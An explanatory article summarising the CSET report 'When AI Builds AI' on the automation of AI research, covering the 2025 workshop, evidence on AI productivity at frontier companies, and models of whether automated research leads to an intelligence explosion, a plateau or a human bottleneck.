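# "When AI Builds AI": the CSET report on automating AI research

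## What the report is and how it was made

*When AI Builds AI*, by Helen Toner, Kendrea Beers and colleagues, is a report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in research to improve AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, published it in January 2026, about six months after the workshop it is based on. CSET, which Georgetown established in January 2019, studies the security implications of new technologies and writes mainly for decision-makers.

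The idea that AI could take over AI research is commonplace at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Toner and colleagues observe that in many other circles almost nobody had heard of the idea, and they held the workshop partly to bring more people into the discussion. They worried that people would no longer understand how the research works and would have too little time to react to its results.

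### The workshop and the authors

CSET held the workshop in July 2025. It lasted a day and a half and was closed to the public. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. They discussed how AI can contribute to AI research, what would follow if that contribution grew quickly or slowly, which signs would distinguish one course from another, and whether governments should act. They also drew up and ranked a long list of possible signs, which the authors later shortened. The group did not settle on strong policy recommendations, so the report offers options.

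Fourteen people wrote the report, and six of them organised the workshop or led the drafting. Toner became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025; she was previously on OpenAI's board, including when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Beers was a fellow at CSET until October 2025, and Colin Shea-Blymyer and Evelyn Yee also worked there. Steve Newman chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, and Saif Khan works at the Institute for Progress (IFP); both are think tanks. The other eight include Kathleen Fisher, a former office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation; Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; and Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft. No author's biography lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer, although a couple list no employer at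 all.

One of the eight, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. The best-known sceptic at the workshop was Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. Kapoor took part in the discussions but, unlike Larsen, did not help write the report. Toner and colleagues thank him as one of six participants who contributed greatly but could not join the writing. The report still includes his view, and two of its diagrams are adapted from a post of his.

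*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Larsen, Kapoor and their co-authors from November 2025, gives a second account of the workshop. They recall using the event to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term and being surprised to find none. Their forecasts for the next few years largely overlapped, but their expectations for the long run remained far apart.

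### What counts as automating AI research

Toner and colleagues define "AI R&D", or AI research for short, as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. The definition includes inventing algorithms, collecting data, developing training procedures, building tools for models to use, and designing and manufacturing better chips, to the extent that the chips improve AI. It excludes using AI to discover drugs or materials.

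"When AI Builds AI" defines the automation of AI research as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. The extreme case is full automation, in which AI systems drive the entire process. Short of that, the report does not draw a clear line between AI that helps a researcher and AI that replaces one, because a single piece of work may pass between a person and a model many times, and it is hard to say which of them produced which part.

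Under this simplified definition, a coding assistant that saves an engineer ten minutes and a system that runs a month of experiments alone both count as automation, so saying that a company "automates AI research" conveys very little without saying how much. The definition also requires a speed-up, so a tool that is popular with engineers but saves no time does not qualify, and time saved is far harder to observe than popularity.

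Other researchers define automated AI research differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked their interviewees about systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They contrast this with a stricter definition from earlier work, under which a system must be able to substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company. Two experts who otherwise agree can therefore give very different dates for "automated AI research" because they define it differently.

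### Training, computing power and agents

Most of these systems are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It is trained on an enormous collection of text. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, then an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the network can produce fluent prose and working code.

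Further training, called post-training, turns this raw predictor into something useful. In part of this training, models imitate good examples. In mathematics and coding, they also generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from whether the attempts succeed (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). This is called reinforcement learning, and a practice setting with its tasks and scoring is called an "environment". Building environments is a large part of AI research today.

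All this uses computing power, or "compute", which means time on very large numbers of specialised chips. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Running the finished model also takes compute, whether customers or the company's own researchers are using it.

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. Engineers make it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a terminal for running code. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and returns the output to the model, which uses it to write the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done or time runs out.

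Suppose a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate pages from the training text would produce a better model. A company wouldn't commit a three-month training run to an untested idea, so the researcher writes code to filter the text, trains one small model on the original text and another on the filtered text, and compares their scores. If the improvement seems likely to hold at full size, the company filters the text for its next large run. An AI agent could write the filter, launch both small runs, watch for crashes and tabulate the results, and a good enough agent could have proposed the idea. Each experiment uses some of the company's limited supply of chips. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may be of little use for predicting what works at the largest scales, though researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases.

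### Good's argument and the comparison with ordinary tools

The idea that this process could reinforce itself is older than the technology. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a machine, once good enough, "can be put to work designing an even better machine". He gave the argument its familiar form in an article he wrote in 1964.

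Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

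Good's argument is short, and its first steps are hard to fault. Its weak point is the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better successor, the successor may be only slightly better or take a long time to build. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress may slow down instead of exploding. Chan and colleagues list such diminishing returns first among the frictions that could hold the process back. Good was also wrong about the date. He called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. This error doesn't undermine his conditional argument, but it is a reason to be cautious about forecasts in this field.

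Good assumed a machine that already exceeded people at everything, but today's version of the idea starts earlier. In the scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, AI first takes on a modest share of AI research, which speeds up the research somewhat. The resulting models take on a larger share, and eventually no part of the work needs a human. Writers often call this loop recursive self-improvement, though many reserve the term for a loop that runs without people.

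Toner and colleagues write that some observers see current practice in the companies as the start of that loop. Others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to digital spreadsheets. Those tools made people much more productive, but people still decided what to do with them.

Feedback between tools and their makers is not new, which gives the sceptical comparison some force. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, and no explosion has followed. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, accept the parallel but say the difference is how much of the work the tool does. Design software speeds up certain steps for a human engineer, whereas an AI system that replaces people on more and more tasks speeds up a growing share of the whole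 process, including the work of improving the AI system. They add that a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. On this account, a spreadsheet and an AI researcher differ in degree until humans do little of the work, and the dispute is over whether that will ever happen.

### The five takeaways

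Toner and colleagues condense their findings into five takeaways:

1. Highly automated AI research could cause major strategic surprise, and although experts disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are, the possibility warrants preparation now.
2. Frontier AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, often with models that they have not yet released, and they use it more as the models improve.
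3. Experts do not agree on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off, and new data may not settle the matter, so it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.
4. Existing evidence, including scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), is too weak to measure or forecast automation, and better indicators would give a clearer picture.
5. Carefully designed transparency measures could improve access to such evidence, nearly all of which now depends on patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

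The authors use "strategic surprise" to mean a large acceleration that happens in secret inside a company and has few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside it. The first takeaway is a claim about what could happen, and the participants broadly agreed on it but disagreed widely about how likely it was. Only the second takeaway mainly describes events already under way, and the authors could draw on people who had watched those events.

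### What a workshop can establish

Companies that sell AI tools have an interest in saying that their own staff rely on them heavily. Toner and colleagues could check those claims against private conversations, at the workshop and elsewhere, and they report that the heavy use is real and "not merely marketing hype". A closed meeting is well suited to this kind of check because employees can speak more freely there than in public. Unlike a questionnaire, it also lets people with opposed views question one another. Toner and colleagues noticed, for instance, that participants repeatedly talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works.

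The same conversations cannot show how much faster the research goes. One successful machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. His account describes the best case, but it leaves out the tasks he did not choose, the time he spent checking the output, and whether his projects finished any sooner. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that the exact productivity gains from AI coding help are unclear. The effect on AI progress as a whole was still in dispute a year after the workshop. In an August 2026 policy report, IFP contrasted Anthropic's benchmarking, which put the company's recent Mythos models on a new and higher trend line, with independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up.

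"When AI Builds AI" reports opinions from a workshop, not a survey. It attributes them to "most", "several" or "some" attendees, without a head count or names. Readers cannot tell whether half the attendees expected a plateau or only a few did.

The interview study by Field and colleagues is more open about this, though even exact counts can prove little with so small a sample. The team interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The team had invited 182 people, whom it found through searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", specialist workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. This method favours people who already take the subject seriously, and CSET's guest list may well have had the same bias. Field and colleagues also publish each participant's type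 of employer, and they found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies, a comparison that CSET's report does not allow.

The workshop's first-hand accounts also describe the models of mid-2025. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI systems produced most of the code inside the companies that build them, which had not been true a year earlier.

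## Which research tasks AI systems already do

Writing code is only one part of AI research, so a company whose models write most of its code may still rely on people for most of its research. Judging how far automation has gone requires identifying the other parts and which of them AI can do. Toner and colleagues found little data on this and offer a rough breakdown as a starting point.

### The tasks that make up AI research

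Research scientists and research engineers do most of the research at a frontier AI company. The scientists mostly propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, decide which ideas to pursue first and allocate computing power. The engineers mostly code and run experiments, fix them when they fail, make them cheaper to run, and build the datasets and environments on which models train. The two jobs overlap, and both depend on other people who raise money, hire staff and manage the hardware.

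Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, divided the work more finely. He interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about their daily work and asked which parts AI might take over. Their descriptions fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen identified eight kinds of task within the first four areas. The table below applies them to the earlier example of removing near-duplicate pages from the training text. The last column gives Owen's 2024 assessment of how easily AI could take over each task.

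| Area | Task | In the duplicate-pages experiment | Outlook in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Deciding that duplicates are worth studying | Harder to automate |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Choosing which models to train and compare | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Writing the filter | Easier to automate |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making the filter fast enough for the full text | Unclear |
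| Designing experiments | Debugging | Finding out why the filter deletes good pages | Easier to automate |
| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Spreading a training run over many chips | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Watching for crashes | Easier to automate |
| Analysing results | Analysing results | Judging whether the filter caused the better score | Harder to automate |

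All eight interviewees expected that over the next five years AI would mainly take over coding and debugging, while people would still form hypotheses and interpret results. One reason was that coding work is easier to check. When an agent fixes a bug, the researcher can rerun the program to see whether the error is gone, so even an unreliable agent is useful. The researcher has no similar test for an interpretation, and may build the next month's work on a wrong one.

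They disagreed about how much this would matter. Two expected that within five years agents would turn a plain description into a working experiment, which could do half or more of their current work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four were in between.

Toner and colleagues assign Owen's areas of hypotheses and experimental design to scientists, running experiments and analysing results to engineers, and the last two areas to both. The match is only approximate. Owen's "designing experiments" contains most of the coding, and his interviewees considered analysing results one of the hardest tasks to automate. Toner and colleagues assign that analysis to engineers even though they list interpreting unexpected results as a scientist's task. A prediction that AI will soon take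 over "engineering" is much bolder if engineering includes working out what a result means.

### What the workshop learned in 2025

When the workshop met, AI helped most with engineering, especially coding. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of how its teams used its coding agent, Claude Code. New data scientists on the infrastructure team gave it the entire codebase, and it explained how the data pipelines depended on one another. During incidents, security engineers gave it stack traces, the records of where a program failed. It helped them solve problems in about a third of the 10 to 15 minutes that manual scanning typically took.

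That saves seven to ten minutes per problem, on work that any large software company has to do. The example shows that staff at an AI company found the tool useful, but it provides little evidence about research in particular.

In an example closer to the research itself, companies use language models to judge other models' outputs, a technique called "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer gives the model an output and a set of criteria, and the model returns a grade that a person once had to give. Companies use this technique to filter training data, to grade solutions to problems and in safety training. It covers more text than any human workforce could read. The decisions feed directly into the next model's training, so the judge's mistakes can end up in that model.

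An employee of a frontier AI company said at the workshop that his employer's in-house AI tools were helping him build about a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. The value of these environments depends on how many of them taught a model anything, which is missing from his account. Like the researcher who saved hours on well-chosen tasks, he was describing his own work and had no comparison with the same work done without AI.

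Toner and colleagues give two reasons why AI companies may gain more from these tools than other firms do. AI companies' researchers know the models well enough to choose tasks that suit them. The companies also tend to build and test new models with their own work in mind, which makes the models better at AI research in particular.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

Toner and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools can slow developers down in some cases. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial run at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It involved 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines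 of code.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

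Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code. METR's trial had a stronger design because the developers defined the task before they knew whether they could use AI, and the outcome was the time they reported spending on it.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning 38%. After the study, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

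This last result is the most relevant to the workshop's evidence. Experienced people who had just done the work with and without AI were wrong even about whether it had sped them up or slowed them down, so an AI researcher's impression that a model saved him hours is weak evidence about his productivity.

The slowdown itself is harder to generalise. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of which were particular to the setting. The developers knew their code very well and had to meet high quality standards, and only 44% had used Cursor before. An AI researcher who needs a short script for a single experiment is in a very different position. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that AI tools are useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail in the same setting.

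METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not establish that AI saved time.

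METR considers them unreliable for another reason. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. Cutting pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers had also started running several agents at once and doing other things while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

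METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than the measured one, but called its data only very weak evidence of the size. Its *Progress Report* (2026) states more definitely that newer models "cause material acceleration". Part of the support for this came from conversations with participants, although the first trial had shown that such impressions can be badly misleading. Developers' unwillingness to give up AI at $50 an hour is still some evidence, since it cost them money.

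A newer experiment avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is real AI research work and the comparison is fair, but it compares one AI model with another, on a single task where success can be measured by timing the script, and METR chose the problem for the participants.

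### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Trials like these cover a few people and tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the company's research as a whole. It estimates that Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 described how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation.

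The grader used a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the Claude work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, but more than 90% of it was at the collaboration level or above.

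The 26% figure depends on where the line between collaborating and leading falls. If Claude improved a little on many tasks just below that line, the share could jump while daily work changed much less. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough to suggest a real change, but the threshold may explain part of its steepness. The figure does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of Anthropic's research without people, or that research goes 26% faster.

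Claude also did both the investigation and the grading, so the same bias could affect both. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access to internal data. A comment on Redwood Research's blog raises a deeper problem with any figure for AI's share of the work, which is that a company with capable AI takes on different work. If cheap agents lead a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, AI's share rises even though people do as much as before.

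### What a share of code can show

Reports on Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* differ on how much of the company's code Claude writes. The Decoder wrote that Claude produced over 90% of it, while The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By either figure, Anthropic's engineers no longer write most of their code by hand.

A post on Redwood Research's blog explains that AI's share of code can grow much faster than useful output, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. Engineers who write only a tenth of their company's code are therefore not necessarily ten times as productive. The post's guess is that AI makes them less than twice as productive. That guess is debatable, but the reasoning holds for any figure based on lines of code.

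In its May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished speed, or how much less time a task takes, from value, or how much more the person gets done of what the team or its leaders care about. Figures on AI use tend to mix the two. If an agent takes a minute to draw a chart that would have taken an hour, but nobody would have spent an hour on it, the agent has saved much less than 59 minutes of useful work.

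Research also involves much besides coding. In July METR (2026) set out a formula for converting faster coding into a speed-up for the researcher as a whole:

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the researcher's overall speed-up, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as ideas and analysis.

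Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast. If extra code cannot replace any other work (σ = 0), the overall speed-up is only 1.8, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. Even infinitely fast coding would then only double the researcher's speed. But a researcher might use extra code to replace other work, for example by testing ten variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. If extra code is a moderately good substitute (σ close to 1), the speed-up is about 2.8, and with σ = 2 it reaches 4.5. METR did not know which value of σ suits AI research, so it tried a range.

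Anthropic accepts much of this. According to TokenFeed, the company called lines of code an imperfect measure and said that an eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the true gain. It also polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that AI raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, which is sensible because the developers METR studied had misjudged their own productivity. Such gains do not by themselves show that AI progress as a whole is speeding up. However, METR later found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding that Cotra (2026) discusses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

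### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern-level goal.

OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the intern in March as a system for tasks of a few days, so the company did not loosen the definition at the last moment. But OpenAI did not say how often the system must succeed, so outsiders cannot check the claim against a fixed standard. The definition would fit a system that finishes such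 tasks nine times out of ten, but also a far less useful one that finishes them only occasionally.

The announcement included measurements of how OpenAI's staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff. For each eight-hour day of human work, the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work. Before June, total agent hours had been lower than total human hours.

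The figure of 3.1 compares running times, so it does not mean that agents did three quarters of the research. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the number describes how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The rise coincided with heavier use of its coding agent, Codex, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

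OpenAI also measured how often the agents succeeded, which is more informative. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to agents, and left out the uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A task of a few days gives an agent many more chances to go wrong, so the "intern" probably still needs a lot of supervision on its longest tasks.

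OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is a system that can advance deep learning and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) under human supervision. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described the longer-term vision as "a whole research lab in a data center". The main difference from the intern, which is given a clear problem by a person, is that this system would have to find a problem worth solving itself. It would also have to notice when an approach has failed. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards this, but that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

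### Who does each step of an experiment

In late 2026, a researcher at a frontier AI company who wanted to test the removal of near-duplicate pages would still choose that question herself. OpenAI said that people set its research priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' text. That fraction probably understates AI's influence, since a one-sentence suggestion can redirect a whole project. Gentic.news reported that in Anthropic's test on real research sessions, the best model chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time by April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025.

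She would then work out the details with a model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. The sessions come from users in many occupations, but the same division of decisions would suit an experiment like this one.

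OpenAI published a second set of measurements, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the rate for all research tasks of that length is probably lower.

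Success rates also vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Owen's interviewees had likewise rated monitoring as easier to automate than performance engineering. Our researcher could therefore leave her two small training runs to an agent overnight with some confidence, but she would have to watch it closely if it rewrote the code that serves the model to users.

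A researcher whose run crashed would probably ask an agent for help before a colleague. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the company's main internal support channels also declined.

Once the runs finished, an agent could tabulate the scores and draft a summary. The researcher would have to decide whether the filter had caused the improvement and whether the result justified a larger experiment. At OpenAI, people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

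The work that people still do takes relatively few hours but has a large effect on the outcome. In 2024, Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning took little of their time, yet a whole project's productivity depended on it. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to fill more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. One such bottleneck had already appeared at Anthropic by mid-2026, when Claude was producing code faster than people could review it.

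## Four accounts of where automation leads

By mid-2026, Claude was producing code faster than Anthropic's staff could review it. A model that reviews code well might remove that bottleneck within months, or the backlog might be an early sign of limits that will hold research to a human pace. Toner and colleagues set out four simplified accounts of how automation could proceed. In two of them, the gains from automation build on one another and either explode or fizzle out. In the other two, people stay essential, either because AI cannot do some of the work (Amdahl's law) or because new work for people keeps appearing (the "expanding pie"). Several of these dynamics could operate at once.

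### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it describes how much faster a whole system runs when only part of it speeds up. Applied to AI research, it describes a future in which AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot devise whole new research programmes or operate data centres. The formula is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

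Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a 100-day project ten times as fast (p = 0.8, s = 10). The part AI cannot do still takes 20 days and the rest takes 8, so the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If AI makes its share a hundred times as fast, the project still takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8 times. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times. METR's formula gives the same answers when extra code cannot replace any other work (σ = 0).

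In this model, research speeds up at first and then levels off at a faster but steady pace, which depends on the people who do the remaining work. Toner and colleagues call that pace manageable. Research at five times today's speed might not feel manageable, since it would produce five years' worth of results every year. The limit also depends heavily on p, the share of the work that AI can speed up. If p is 95%, the limit is 20 times today's speed, and if p is 99%, it is 100 times. The model is reassuring only if p stops growing well short of 100%.

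Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, gives an example of work that AI might remain unable to do. A researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to give it computing power. As long as chips are scarce, companies will divide them through bureaucracy and office politics, which Ball thinks are much harder to automate than coding. However, a company that trusted its models' judgement could avoid this delay by letting them assign the chips.

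### The expanding pie

In the expanding-pie model, the list of research tasks grows, rather than staying fixed as it does under Amdahl's law. Each time AI takes over some of the work, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. People therefore remain central to research, even though it may move very fast.

Ball imagines a brilliant researcher with an army of automated junior researchers, who run many variations on her idea. She writes no code, but she now has to decide which of 500 results to believe, a job that hardly existed when she ran five experiments a month. OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to fill more of its researchers' time, which fits the expanding pie and Amdahl's law equally well. Under Amdahl's law, people are left with old work that delays everything else, while in the expanding pie they take on new work that makes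 more progress possible, so there is no fixed ceiling.

The weakness of this model is that people stay central only if new tasks appear at least as fast as AI systems learn to do them. Code review is one such task at Anthropic, but companies can train AI systems to do that too. If each new human task lasts for only one generation of AI systems, people will soon struggle to find a role, and the outcome will look much more like one of the two compounding models.

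### Gains that compound

Toner and colleagues call their other two accounts versions of a "productivity-multiplier model". In both, AI takes over an ever larger share of the research.

In the explosive account, the self-reinforcing loop described earlier makes progress faster and faster. AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive than it would be with people alone, then 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as productive. Some tasks can't be automated at first, but faster research soon produces models that can do them. Human involvement in the research and understanding of it fall towards zero, and AI systems become far more capable than people.

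In the version where progress fizzles, automation also spreads, but the research yields too little to drive further rounds of improvement, and capabilities level off fairly early. People may have just as small a role in this version, with AI doing nearly all of the research even as progress slows.

Whether the gains explode or fizzle depends first on how quickly good ideas run out. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions one, removing duplicated text from training data, which a company can discover only once. The researcher in the earlier example set out to test the same idea.

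The opposing consideration is the number of researchers that AI could supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research, at running costs similar to today's, one frontier company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers. At the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

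Ball describes a wide range of possible results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that researchers at a single company make AI about four times as efficient each year. If ten times as many researchers found ten times the gains, AI would become 40 times as efficient each year, though Ball thinks this unlikely. Automated researchers might instead double the rate of improvement, or raise it by a fifth. In his most pessimistic case, they only speed up discoveries that people would have made anyway.

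### The returns parameter

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expressed this contest as a single number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far. If r is 1, doubling total research makes software twice as efficient.

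Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. To double cumulative effort, the AI researchers must do as much research as everyone has done so far, so each doubling requires twice as much work as the last. But the last doubling made the software 2^r times as efficient, so the same chips now do 2^r times as much research per day. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before.

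With r = 1.2, that ratio is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half months. The times shrink by a constant ratio, so they add up to a finite total even if the series never ends:

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years

On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes six and a half years, the first ten take about thirty, and the total time grows without limit. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

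When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows but does not stop. The early plateau in the fizzle model therefore requires something more, such as a limit on how good the software can get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can improve by a factor of two at most. A fizzle could also start with a large jump, because replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions would speed up research immediately, even if the effect then faded.

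Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the explosive series also needs a correction, because equations of this kind treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps. Developers build a better system, then use it to build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If it has any minimum, however short, only a finite number of cycles fit into a given period, and each adds a finite gain, so capabilities cannot reach infinity in finite time. They could do so only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

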